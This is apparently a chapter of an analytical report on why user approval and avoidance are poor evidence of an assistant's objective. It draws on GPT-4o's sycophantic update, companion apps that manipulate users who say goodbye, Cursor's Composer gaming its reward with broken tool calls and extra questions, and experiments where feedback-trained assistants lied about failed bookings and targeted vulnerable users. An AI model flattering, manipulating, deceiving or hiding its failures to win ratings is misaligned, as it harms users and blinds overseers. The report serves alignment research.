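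## Incidents and experiments in which users stayed with a failing assistant

Avoidance may be weak evidence of a wrong objective, but if people keep using an assistant and rate it highly, a developer can often reasonably conclude that it is giving them what they want. Most people eventually give up on a system that works against them. But an assistant trained to win its users' approval will tend to get it even when its advice is bad, so its popularity is almost no evidence about its objective.

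### An update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it had made the model sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model also fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers with several reward signals and making high-scoring answers more likely. The signals include correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes to the model's memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting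 sycophancy.

In an invented example of how this can happen, a frank answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. With weights of 0.8 for the main signal and 0.2 for approval, the frank answer scores higher overall, by 7.4 to 6.6. If the weights shift to 0.6 and 0.4, then even though nobody has decided that flattery is good, the flattering answer scores higher, by 7.2 to 6.8.

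OpenAI's offline tests, which score a model on prepared questions, generally looked good. In an A/B test, which compares versions of a product on different groups of users, the small number of people who tried the new model seemed to like it. OpenAI judges A/B tests by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, the kinds of signal that might have shown users avoiding the model. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they weren't explicitly testing for sycophancy, and OpenAI had no pre-launch evaluation for it. The company launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

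The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. OpenAI spent the weekend monitoring early use and internal signals, including user feedback. By Sunday it was clear that the model wasn't behaving as intended. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and started restoring the earlier version on Monday.

So user signals misled OpenAI before the launch and helped it correct the mistake afterwards. OpenAI doesn't explain the difference, but scale may be part of it. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports 500 million weekly ChatGPT users. If one user in a thousand strongly objected to the new model, a test on 10,000 people would include about 10 of them, too few to affect an average rating much. The full launch would reach 500,000 of them, and many would describe what was wrong. Time may also matter. OpenAI blamed the fault on too much attention to short-term feedback, and users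 who like being praised at first can find it unsettling after many answers.

This is better evidence of a wrong objective than most of the cases in the chat logs. OpenAI's Model Spec discouraged sycophancy before the update, so the intended behaviour was already on record. Investigators also knew what the new reward measured, and the model's behaviour changed as one would expect from rewarding approval. Still, OpenAI said only that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. It introduced several changes together and did not report retraining the model with only the thumbs signal removed, which would have shown how much that signal contributed.

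The experts' unease came closest to catching the problem before launch, but one success doesn't show how reliable it is. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. If testers had also felt that four harmless ones were slightly off, their warning about the April update would have been weak evidence of a problem. The company has since said that it will let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when the A/B results look good.

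### Users who wanted GPT-4o back

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, many users were upset to lose the models they had been using. *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2025) reports that some had treated those models as therapists, friends or romantic partners. OpenAI soon brought GPT-4o back for paying users. This was the earlier GPT-4o, not the version it had withdrawn in April.

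One explanation is that GPT-5 was worse, at least as people first experienced it. Developers complained of degraded performance. GPT-5 in ChatGPT was several models of different strength, and a "router" sent each request to one of them. OpenAI acknowledged faults in the router and said it had fixed them. A user whose difficult question went to a weak model would have had good reason to prefer GPT-4o, and her complaint would have been evidence of a capability failure.

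People may also have missed being flattered. That would fit the complaints from those who had used GPT-4o for company, but they might also have missed a familiar manner that was warm without being sycophantic. Goldman reports no measurement of flattery in either model. If GPT-5 did flatter people less, some of the backlash could have been a reaction to an improvement, and a developer who treated it as evidence of misalignment would have changed the model for the worse.

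The change also disrupted people's routines. ChatGPT's users used to pick a model from a menu, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called a "very confusing mess". Now the router picked for them, and many objected to losing control. People who had learned how to phrase requests for one model had to relearn this for another. They might have complained about any forced replacement, even one that was better and just as flattering.

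OpenAI restored GPT-4o, repaired the router and raised usage limits at about the same time, so we can't tell from its response which explanation mattered most. The company could have learned more by giving randomly chosen groups different remedies. If repairing the router had satisfied a group, the likely cause would be poor performance. If people had come back only for a version of GPT-5 with the same abilities and a more flattering manner, the likely cause would be flattery. If complaints had faded over a few weeks without any remedy, that would suggest the change had disrupted users' routines. The reaction is good evidence that people were attached to GPT-4o, but very weak evidence about whether either model had the right objective.

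### Whether people prefer to be agreed with

Experiments can vary an assistant's sycophancy without changing the rest of the product. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first tested how readily 11 existing models took a user's side. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, selecting posts in which the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the poster 51 per cent of the time.

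They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of these disputes and read a reply that either affirmed or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot for eight rounds. Compared with the other group, those who talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves as 25 per cent more in the right and were 10 per cent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were 13 per cent more likely to say they would use it again for similar questions.

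However, the study compared two extremes. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report in a preprint of the same title that they told one chatbot to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite. Participants may have preferred the first chatbot because it flattered them or because the second condemned them. Nobody had established who was at fault in the live conversations, so the critical chatbot must sometimes have been unfair. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral version, and explain that people often took "neutral" replies as approval. They also measured what participants said they would do, not whether participants came back.

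*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) includes a study in which 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic chatbot, a challenging one, and a neutral one that offered several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. Participants were not told which was which, and chose the one they would most like to continue with. The sycophantic chatbot received 54.6 per cent of the choices, compared with the third or so expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging one were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice.

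That preference isn't necessarily a mistake, since someone who has had a bad day may want comfort from a chatbot. To look for longer-term downsides, Ibrahim and colleagues ran a three-week study in which 1,364 people either discussed personal matters with one of the three chatbots or used no chatbot. Those with the sycophantic version consistently found the conversations more helpful than those with the neutral one, but by the end they were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale).

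The difference is small, and the researchers had preregistered this measure as exploratory. They found no significant change in how much time people spent with others. But if the effect is real, it would not show up in the assistant's own log, because the harm would be in users' conversations with other people. Users felt understood by the assistant, rated the conversations highly and became more inclined to turn to it for advice.

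Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found that participants liked a chatbot less when it was told to be more sycophantic. The 1,500 participants each made decisions in ten of thirty tasks, such as dividing money with a stranger, choosing investments or forecasting the stock market. Before deciding, they said which way they were leaning. They then talked to an ordinary chatbot, talked to the more sycophantic version, or decided without any chat. After each chat, they rated the chatbot and made a choice with real consequences about whether to use it again. They rated the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable, and somewhat fewer wanted to use it again, though the evidence for this last difference was weak (*p* < 0.10).

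These results are compatible with the preference for sycophancy in the other experiments, because the ordinary chatbot in this one was already sycophantic. It gave 63 per cent more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it, about as one-sided as the average of 102 other models that the researchers tested. People may like moderate agreement but dislike a great deal of it. The subject probably matters too, since a counterargument is more useful to someone choosing investments than to someone describing a quarrel with her sister.

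If people do prefer a moderate amount of flattery, avoidance would reveal excessive flattery, such as may have occurred in April 2025, but not the usual amount. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already be close to the level of validation users like best, in which case competition for users would neither increase the flattery much nor remove it.

A sycophantic assistant can also be worth using. In the same experiment, people who had talked to the ordinary chatbot ended up further from their initial leanings than people who had no chat. The gap between participants who had leaned in opposite directions shrank by 0.22 standard deviations, although 82 per cent of the 249 researchers who made predictions beforehand had expected the chatbot to push people further apart. On tasks with a correct answer, the chatbot improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. Apparently it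 supplied enough useful information to outweigh its bias. Continued use of a sycophantic assistant therefore doesn't prove that its users have been fooled.

People can recognise sycophancy when they are asked questions written to detect it. On such questions, participants in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) rated chatbots built to be highly sycophantic more than two standard deviations higher for sycophancy than chatbots built not to be. But when Cheng and colleagues asked for general impressions, participants frequently called the sycophantic chatbot "objective", "fair" or "honest". A developer who wants users to report flattery may have to ask about it directly, because a general rating combines it with everything they enjoyed.

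### Good ratings for harmful conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) found evidence of a similar pattern in ordinary use. The study used AI classifiers to examine 1.5 million Claude conversations from Anthropic's logs for one week in December 2025. It looked for conversations that could "disempower" a user by giving her false beliefs about reality, replacing her value judgments with the assistant's, or leading her to act against her own values. In one pattern, the assistant confirmed elaborate stories about being stalked or watched. In another, it wrote romantic messages with instructions on when to send them, and users seemed to send them unchanged.

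Even the most common severe risk, that of distorting the user's view of reality, appeared in only 0.076 per cent of conversations. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software.

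These figures measure the potential for harm, because conversation logs seldom show what users value or what they did next. The researchers also found signs that users had adopted a distorted view of reality in 0.048 per cent of conversations, and signs that they had acted against their own values in 0.018 per cent. They think these two rates are probably lower bounds, because users who regret following the assistant's advice may never return to say so.

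The classifiers were also imprecise. In the validation, more than 95 per cent of ratings fell within one level of a human's, but the scale had only four levels: none, mild, moderate and severe. A classifier that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level of the human rating for all but the severe ones.

To find out whether users noticed a problem, Sharma and colleagues examined a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For all three kinds of disempowerment risk, conversations with a moderate or severe risk received a higher share of thumbs-up than the average conversation. So did conversations in which the user had apparently come to believe something false, as one would expect if the user didn't know it was false.

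Ratings were well below average when users had acted against their own values. Some had sent a message that the assistant wrote and then told it things like "I regretted it instantly" or "it wasn't me". These low ratings partly result from the method, because the classifiers used expressions of regret to identify such cases. Even so, the contrast suggests why the timing of a rating matters. A user who rates a draft when it arrives is judging how well it reads, while a week later she could judge how sending it affected her relationship.

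People who press a feedback button aren't typical users, and each rating covered a whole conversation, not just the passage that worried the researchers. Users might also have rated a more careful answer even higher. The results therefore show only that users didn't mark these conversations down, not that people prefer to be disempowered. A developer who used thumbs-down ratings to choose conversations for review would tend to miss these.

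The researchers also tested one of the preference models that Anthropic uses in training, which score answers in place of human judges. They wrote 360 requests designed to elicit disempowering answers from an assistant, generated 32 answers to each, and had the preference model score them. Picking the highest-scoring answers did not much change the share that were disempowering. So the model's scores didn't show the apparent bias in the users' ratings, but they wouldn't have corrected the problem either.

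### Goodbyes that keep people talking

In these studies, people stayed with an assistant because they liked it. An assistant can also prolong a conversation that someone is trying to end. Many companion apps, which offer a chatbot as a friend or partner, have a commercial reason to do this because they earn money from subscriptions or advertising.

In 2025, researchers tested how six of the most downloaded companion apps responded to a goodbye. They had GPT play a user, exchange four pairs of messages with the companion, and then send a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". They collected 200 replies from each app, and two people checked each reply for emotional manipulation.

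| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
| --- | --- |
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The researchers' headline figure of 37 per cent is the average for the first five apps. It would be 31 per cent if it included Flourish, an app focused on mental health and wellbeing. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies implied that leaving would hurt the companion, demanded an answer, hinted at something the user would miss, ignored the goodbye, or described physically holding the user back.

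To measure the effect of these tactics, the researchers had 1,161 American adults talk to a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot replied with a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative ones, and participants could leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes. In another experiment, 1,137 other people read a short exchange that ended with one of these replies and rated, from 0 to 100, how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

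| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Extra seconds in the chat | Intent to stop using the app |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Hints at something the user will miss | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Describes holding the user back | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Presses for an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Says the user is leaving too soon | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Says the companion needs the user | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

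All five tactics kept people longer. The most effective was "before you go, I want to say one more thing", which multiplied the number of messages by more than 14. The factor is so large partly because people sent almost nothing after a neutral farewell. The tactic added between three and four messages and about 80 seconds.

Participants reported how they had felt when the companion's reply arrived. Curiosity helped to explain the extra use when the companion hinted at something more to say, but enjoyment and guilt explained none of it. Anger led people to send more messages but not to stay longer, which is consistent with a short retort. Among 250 participants who wrote back after a manipulative reply, 75 per cent repeated that they were leaving and 43 per cent answered politely, some of them reassuring the chatbot.

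In another experiment with 1,160 people, the "one more thing" message worked as well after 5 minutes of conversation as after 15. Curiosity again helped explain the effect and enjoyment didn't, but the curiosity people reported accounted for only 6 or 7 extra seconds. If the total effect was similar to the 80 seconds in the first experiment, either most of it had another cause, perhaps politeness, or the questionnaire measured curiosity poorly.

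A developer who measured engagement would count all of this as success. Measuring users' intent to leave the app would reveal a problem with some of the tactics. Intent to leave rose from 46 after a neutral farewell to 74 when the companion described holding the user back, and to 70 when it said that it needed the user. The "one more thing" message held people longest, but its score of 43 was not significantly different from that of the neutral farewell. These ratings came from people imagining an app they had never used, so they are only a rough guide to what real customers would do after repeated goodbyes like these.

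The audit also doesn't show why the apps responded as they did. A company may have told its chatbot to discourage people from leaving, training on engagement may have produced the habit, or the model may have learned it from human dialogue. A later section covers experiments in which training taught a model to manipulate users. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers chose popular characters at random, and a character written as a possessive lover would probably try to keep the user from leaving whatever the company wanted. Flourish sent none of these messages, which shows that a companion app can avoid them. It doesn't show that the other companies intended them, because Flourish may differ from the other apps in its underlying model as well as its purpose.

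Whatever their origin, the messages work against a wish that the user has just stated. In the model of the potato chips at the party, by contrast, an observer had to infer that the guest wanted to stop. Because the user has said goodbye, an app could count the time spent afterward separately from other use and treat it as a possible warning instead of as engagement.

### Staying because everyone else does

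People can also use a product willingly, understand what it does to them and still wish it didn't exist. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues studied this in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), using TikTok and Instagram. In experiments with real payments, college students wanted money to give up one of these apps while their fellow students kept it, but many would have preferred that everyone, including themselves, lose access.

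The reason is that other people's use makes leaving worse. Suppose a student values being on an app with her friends at 2, being the only one without it at −3, and nobody having it at 5. She stays because 2 is better than −3, and each of her friends stays for the same reason. An economist who asked how much she would need to be paid to leave by herself would conclude that the app is worth 5 to her, the difference between 2 and −3. Yet she would be 3 better off if nobody had it. In the earlier rule for leaving, everyone else's use has lowered *B*, the value of her best alternative.

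Assistants could create a similar trap without any social network. If an office worker's colleagues all draft their letters with AI, her employer may come to expect twice as many letters a day. She can't go back to writing her own without falling behind, even if she and her colleagues would all prefer the old pace. Her steady use would then be weak evidence that she is glad to have the assistant. The social media results don't establish how common this is with assistants, which people often use alone and for tasks where nobody else's choice matters. A survey could begin to find out by asking users whether they would give up the assistant on their own, and whether they would want it gone if everyone else had to give it up too.

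## Training on avoidance signals: how systems learn to suppress them

If a developer trains an assistant to provoke fewer bad reactions, it will probably provoke fewer. But this can happen either because the assistant serves people better or because its failures no longer show up in the records. Let *m* be the share of requests that lead to a recorded bad reaction, such as a deleted draft. Then

*m* = *e* × *p* × *q* × *r*,

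where *e* is the chance that the assistant attempts the task, *p* is the chance that the attempt fails the user, *q* is the chance that she reacts to the failure, and *r* is the chance that the developer's records include her reaction.

Suppose an assistant receives 100 requests, attempts all of them, and fails on 20. Users react to half of the failures, and the log records every reaction. The table shows four ways to lower *m*.

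| Change | *e* | *p* | *q* | *r* | *m* | Failed attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.10 | 20 |
| Fail half as often | 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.05 | 10 |
| Decline the 20 hardest requests | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.04 | 8 |
| Hide failures from users | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.04 | 20 |
| Lose records of reactions | 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 20 |

Failing half as often is the only change that makes the assistant better at its work, but it has the smallest effect on *m*. When the assistant declines the hardest requests, *p* also falls, because I assumed that 12 of those 20 attempts would have failed. A developer who wants to know whether a lower *p* means the assistant has improved therefore has to compare *p* on the same tasks before and after the change.

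The formula leaves out bad reactions to good work. If users react badly to a fraction *f* of successful attempts, the measured rate becomes

*m* = *e* × *r* × [*p* × *q* + (1 − *p*) × *f*].

An assistant can then lower *m* by dropping good behaviour that annoys people, such as admitting that it doesn't know.

### Coding tools that learn from their users

The company Cursor has described both avoided tasks and lost records in a deployed product, its coding agent Composer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, explains how the company trains the agent. Cursor releases a version, converts users' responses into rewards, adjusts the model and tests it for regressions. The cycle takes about five hours, so users can get several new versions in a day.

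An agent reads files and runs commands through structured requests called tool calls. Cursor originally discarded training examples that contained an invalid call, and its Composer model learned to produce invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Those tasks then received a reward of zero, so Composer avoided the penalty for failing them.

Training probably encouraged broken calls, even though it never rewarded them, because the probabilities of a model's possible actions must add up to one. Suppose success scores +1, failure scores −1, and Composer has a 20 per cent chance of succeeding at a task. A valid attempt scores −0.6 on average, so training makes attempts less likely and everything else more likely, including broken calls. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as negative examples. If a broken call also scores −1, attempting the task is again the better choice.

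Composer also learned to avoid risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. This lowered *e*. Cursor wants the agent to ask when a request is ambiguous, but its reward function did not discourage asking too often. The share of responses with edits would have collapsed if the company had not noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward.

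In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, users kept 2.28 per cent more of the agent's edits and sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and delays fell by 10.3 per cent. These results are encouraging, but the first two could occur because the agent made edits less often (a fall in *e*). Suppose users keep 90 per cent of 80 easy edits and 40 per cent of 20 risky ones, or 80 per cent overall. If the agent asks questions instead of making ten of the risky edits, users keep 76 of the remaining 90, or 84 per cent, even though no edit has improved. Jackson and colleagues don't report how often Composer made an edit in these tests. Faster replies may also have put users in a better mood.

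Doing less can be a real improvement, as it was for Cursor's autocomplete feature. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of its reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the user would accept a suggestion with probability *a*, showing it earns on average

0.75*a* − 0.25(1 − *a*) = *a* − 0.25,

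so the model should show it only when *a* is above 25 per cent. The new model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. If that increase is relative, users accepted about as many suggestions as before, since 0.79 × 1.28 is 1.01. The model had mostly stopped making suggestions that people would have rejected.

Acceptance can still be the wrong target. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that focusing heavily on acceptance could favour many short, simple suggestions, so the company began optimising for how much accepted code people kept, among other measures.

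### Whether real users prevent cheating

Jackson and colleagues concede that training on live use gives a model more ways to cheat, but argue that cheating is harder to sustain. In a simulation, a model that cheats just gets a higher score. Real users are trying to get work done and will complain when the model cheats, so developers can treat each attempt as a bug report.

This argument is strong for failures that users notice. If an agent starts deleting the wrong files, users will soon object. But the argument assumes, as Jackson and colleagues say, that the reward captures what users want. When users can't see a failure, *q* is zero and they have nothing to report. In the SWE-chat data, programmers kept more of the agent's lines in the sessions that produced the least secure code. A reward for edits that users keep would have reinforced those flaws. Composer's users respond within about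 an hour of an edit, but a security flaw may not cause trouble for months.

Cursor expects feedback to become less frequent but clearer as agents take on longer tasks, because users will judge a finished result. That will help where people can check the result. But Greenblatt's agents did long stretches of work that looked complete but wasn't, so users may also become easier to fool.

Users could see that Composer was asking too many questions, but Cursor discovered even this problem by monitoring how often Composer edited code. The developers needed a measure besides the reward to understand what users' reactions meant.

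### Manipulating the users who can be manipulated

Williams, Carroll and colleagues ran the founding experiment on *q* in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had trained to behave safely, and had other language models play its users. After each round of conversations, training made highly rated replies more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. They chose four settings where they expected problems.

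| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the assistant learned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for a harmful wish | To encourage the wish |
| Booking a trip with a tool that fails | Not mentioning the error | To claim success, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice about a risky action | The user trying it and enjoying it | To leave out the drawbacks |
| Political questions | Agreement | To agree with extreme views |

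The booking task is the clearest case of signal suppression. The tool never works, so every booking fails, but the user can't see the tool. She tends to give a bad rating if the assistant mentions the error and a good one if it lies. Training therefore lowers *q* without changing *p*.

In the therapy setting, the researchers then made only 2 per cent of users vulnerable, meaning that they would reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to give those users harmful encouragement and behaved appropriately with everyone else. An assistant that treats everyone alike should avoid such encouragement, because the other 98 per cent punish it, but one that can tell the two groups apart earns more reward by treating them differently. The vulnerable users' descriptions hinted that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but Williams and colleagues report that the result didn't depend on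 this wording.

One of the two remedies tested, mixing in standard safety training, did little to reduce the harm, even when it made up 75 per cent of the data. It did improve the model's scores on sycophancy and toxicity tests, so a developer who relied on those tests could have thought the model was safer.

The other remedy was to have a second model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking task the assistant stopped lying and learned to steer users away from booking instead, for instance by raising doubts about the weather in New York. The filter caught lies more reliably than this subtler steering, so training could still reward it. Even when the filter removed most harmful conversations, training on the borderline ones that remained could teach the model to be consistently harmful.

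These users were simulated and designed to reward bad behaviour, so the experiment shows what training does with such feedback, but not how many real people give it. Williams and colleagues reply that a small minority is enough, which the 2 per cent result supports. They also cite a concurrent study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback led models to mislead real evaluators about factual and coding questions. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) cites both studies and a 2026 study by Hu and colleagues as evidence that feedback training, misaligned examples and conversations with biased users can produce manipulation or wider dishonesty. It also lists newer remedies, including rewards aimed specifically at deception.

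### Training on hearts

Meta has tested feedback training on real users, although the target was a positive reaction. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict which replies from the Meta AI chatbot would receive a heart, or "Love Reaction". They used the prediction as a reward, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety, and compared three versions in a live test with at least a million prompts each.

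| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often give a heart as they end a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The most heavily trained version learned to say goodbye at the wrong time, sometimes in consecutive replies. Users gave hearts to about 0.1 per cent of messages, so the 28 per cent increase in hearts meant about 280 more per million replies, while about 21,000 more replies per million contained "bye".

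Both trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions. Some users may have welcomed that, since many such questions are just offers of more help. But an assistant that closes conversations also gives people less chance to object. If Meta had trained it to reduce complaints in the next message, the training could have rewarded it for ending the conversation. The companion apps in the farewell study had the opposite fault of trying to keep users from leaving.

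Hearts had looked like a sensible choice because Han and colleagues found that people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be using the chatbot in the second week. But that correlation came from chatbots not yet trained to earn hearts, so it doesn't imply that extra hearts won by cheerful goodbyes will bring people back. The heart predictor also penalised some justified refusals. The *f* term covers this case, in which users react coldly to an answer that rightly refuses them. OpenAI's thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal probably contributed to GPT-4o's sycophancy in a similar way.

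### GPT-5's router

OpenAI has also trained on a form of avoidance. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) states that the router, which chose a model for each request, was continuously trained on signals including when users switched models, which responses people preferred, and measured correctness.

A user's switch to a stronger model is often good evidence that the router chose badly, but she may switch because she misses GPT-4o. A router could reduce switching by picking the right model or by picking one whose wrong answers sound convincing. Measuring correctness helps prevent the latter, at least on questions whose answers someone can check.

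Most ChatGPT users no longer have this arrangement. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* reports that OpenAI removed the router for free users and those on the $5 plan and made the fast GPT-5.2 Instant their default. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company gave Plus and Pro subscribers a single model for quick and deeper answers, with a slider for effort. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, automatic switching to deeper reasoning ended for those subscribers on 14 September 2026, except for safety purposes.

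ChatGPT Business still has a setting that lets the system add thinking automatically, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*. OpenAI doesn't say there whether it trains that feature on users' choices. The 2025 description is therefore evidence that a large company has trained on switching, but not that ChatGPT does so now.

### Why a system might interfere with the signal

Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong studied a similar problem before chatbots were common. Their paper *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016) examines how to stop a learning machine from avoiding interruption. Suppose a robot gets a reward of 1 for sorting boxes indoors and 1.6 for fetching one from outside, but a person stops half of its trips outside because of rain, and it gets nothing for those. Its average reward outside is 0.8, so it learns to stay indoors. The person only wanted to keep it dry, but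 the interruptions changed what it was trying to do. If the robot could disable its off switch, it might learn to do that instead.

The solution is to keep interruptions from affecting the robot's estimates of what its actions are worth. Two standard learning methods differ here. After each action, they move their estimate of its value toward

Q-learning: reward + γ × (value of the best next action)

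SARSA: reward + γ × (value of the next action actually taken),

where γ is a discount on future rewards. If a person forces the next action, SARSA includes the cost of being stopped, while Q-learning carries on as though the robot could have chosen freely. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible under certain conditions and that a modified form of SARSA can be too.

A system that ignores interruptions has no incentive to prevent them, but it also can't learn from them that it was doing something wrong. In the off-switch game, switching the machine off was useful because the machine treated it as information about what the human wanted. Developers can still learn from interruptions by studying them and correcting the system separately, without giving it the goal of reducing interruptions.

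A system can also change the person who gives the feedback. Charles Evans and Atoosa Kasirzadeh call this "user tampering" in their work on recommender systems (2023). Suppose moderate posts get a click half the time. Polarising posts get one only 40 per cent of the time for the first ten days, but they change the user's tastes and get one 70 per cent of the time afterwards. With one post a day for 100 days, moderate posts get 50 clicks on average and polarising posts get 67. An algorithm that plans over the full period will therefore choose polarising posts, even though one that plans only one post ahead would choose moderate ones.

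Short planning horizons offer some protection, but not enough. In experiments by Williams and colleagues, conversations lasted only one or two exchanges, yet the assistant could still influence the user's rating because the user gave it after reading the reply. Extending conversations to as many as ten steps did not make the harm significantly worse, though the researchers attribute this to unstable training and expect better training methods to produce more effective manipulation.

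In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Micah Carroll and colleagues asked which preferences should count when a person's preferences change. Suppose an assistant persuades someone to try smoking, and she enjoys it. The advice was bad by her earlier preferences but good by her later ones. Judging by later preferences rewards manipulation, but always judging by earlier ones would penalise a coach who helped someone come to enjoy exercise. Carroll and colleagues compared eight definitions of alignment and found that each either permitted undesirable influence or was too cautious.

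This is also a problem for the formula. *p* is the chance that the assistant fails the user, but if the assistant can change what she wants, someone has to decide which of her preferences define failure, and they can't determine that from any log of reactions.

### Learning from complaints without rewarding silence

Developers can use complaints in training without treating them as a score to minimise. In *DRIFT*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) used WildFeedback, a collection of conversations of which about 12 per cent showed dissatisfaction and 5 per cent satisfaction. For each reply that had dissatisfied someone, they showed the model the complaint and told it to write a better answer. They then trained the model to prefer its new answer to the old one, and repeated the process.

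They tested two Qwen2.5 models on AlpacaEval2, where an AI judge compares their answers with a reference model's. The last column corrects for the judge's preference for long answers.

| Model | Win rate | Win rate corrected for length |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 billion parameters, before | 37.7% | 39.7% |
| After two rounds of DRIFT | 46.6% | 42.7% |
| 14 billion parameters, before | 36.7% | 43.6% |
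| After two rounds of DRIFT | 45.3% | 44.9% |

Correcting for answer length reduces gains of about 9 points to 3.0 and 1.3, so longer answers may explain much of the improvement. Scores on WildBench, a test of difficult real requests, rose by about 6 per cent. The old replies came from earlier versions of ChatGPT, so the models may also have improved by moving away from an older system's answers. Training against randomly chosen replies from the same log would show how much the complaints contributed.

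A 2026 method gets a more detailed lesson from each follow-up. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, have the model reconsider a reply after seeing the user's next message. For each token, or piece of text, *y*ᵢ in the reply, they calculate

*A*ᵢ = log [P(*y*ᵢ | conversation, next message) / P(*y*ᵢ | conversation)],

where both probabilities also depend on the earlier part of the reply. Training makes a token less likely if *A*ᵢ is negative. In their example, a user asks for "YES or NO" and the assistant answers "YES, water is wet." The user objects that she wanted only yes or no. If the objection cuts the model's probability for "water" from 0.5 to 0.05, *A*ᵢ is log 0.1, or about −2.3, and training discourages the extra words while leaving "YES" mostly alone.

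Training on 14,000 real conversations raised Qwen3-8B's length-corrected AlpacaEval2 score from 49.3 to 51.9 and improved its results on tests of instruction-following, creative writing and knowledge. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval2 but fell from 9.0 to 7.8 on a test of hard mathematics and coding problems. Two other models mostly made small gains.

In these experiments, the models had little opportunity to suppress complaints because they learned from a fixed log of people reacting to other models' replies, and they could not change those reactions. A developer who repeatedly trained a live assistant this way would lose that protection. Kleine Buening and colleagues also needed a next message to learn from, so they left out the conversations in which the user wrote only once, about 6,000 of 20,000. The model therefore learned nothing from people who left after one message,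 whether they were disgusted or satisfied.

Users' silence about some failures would matter even if the assistant never learned to manipulate anyone. Suppose it fails on 20 requests in 100 and users complain about 10 of the failures. If training removed all 10 complaints by fixing their causes, *m* would fall to zero while 10 failures remained. That would be a large improvement, but someone reading the log could conclude that the assistant had no failures left. The gains reported for both methods also come from benchmarks, so they don't show whether live users would have less to complain about.

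### Remedies

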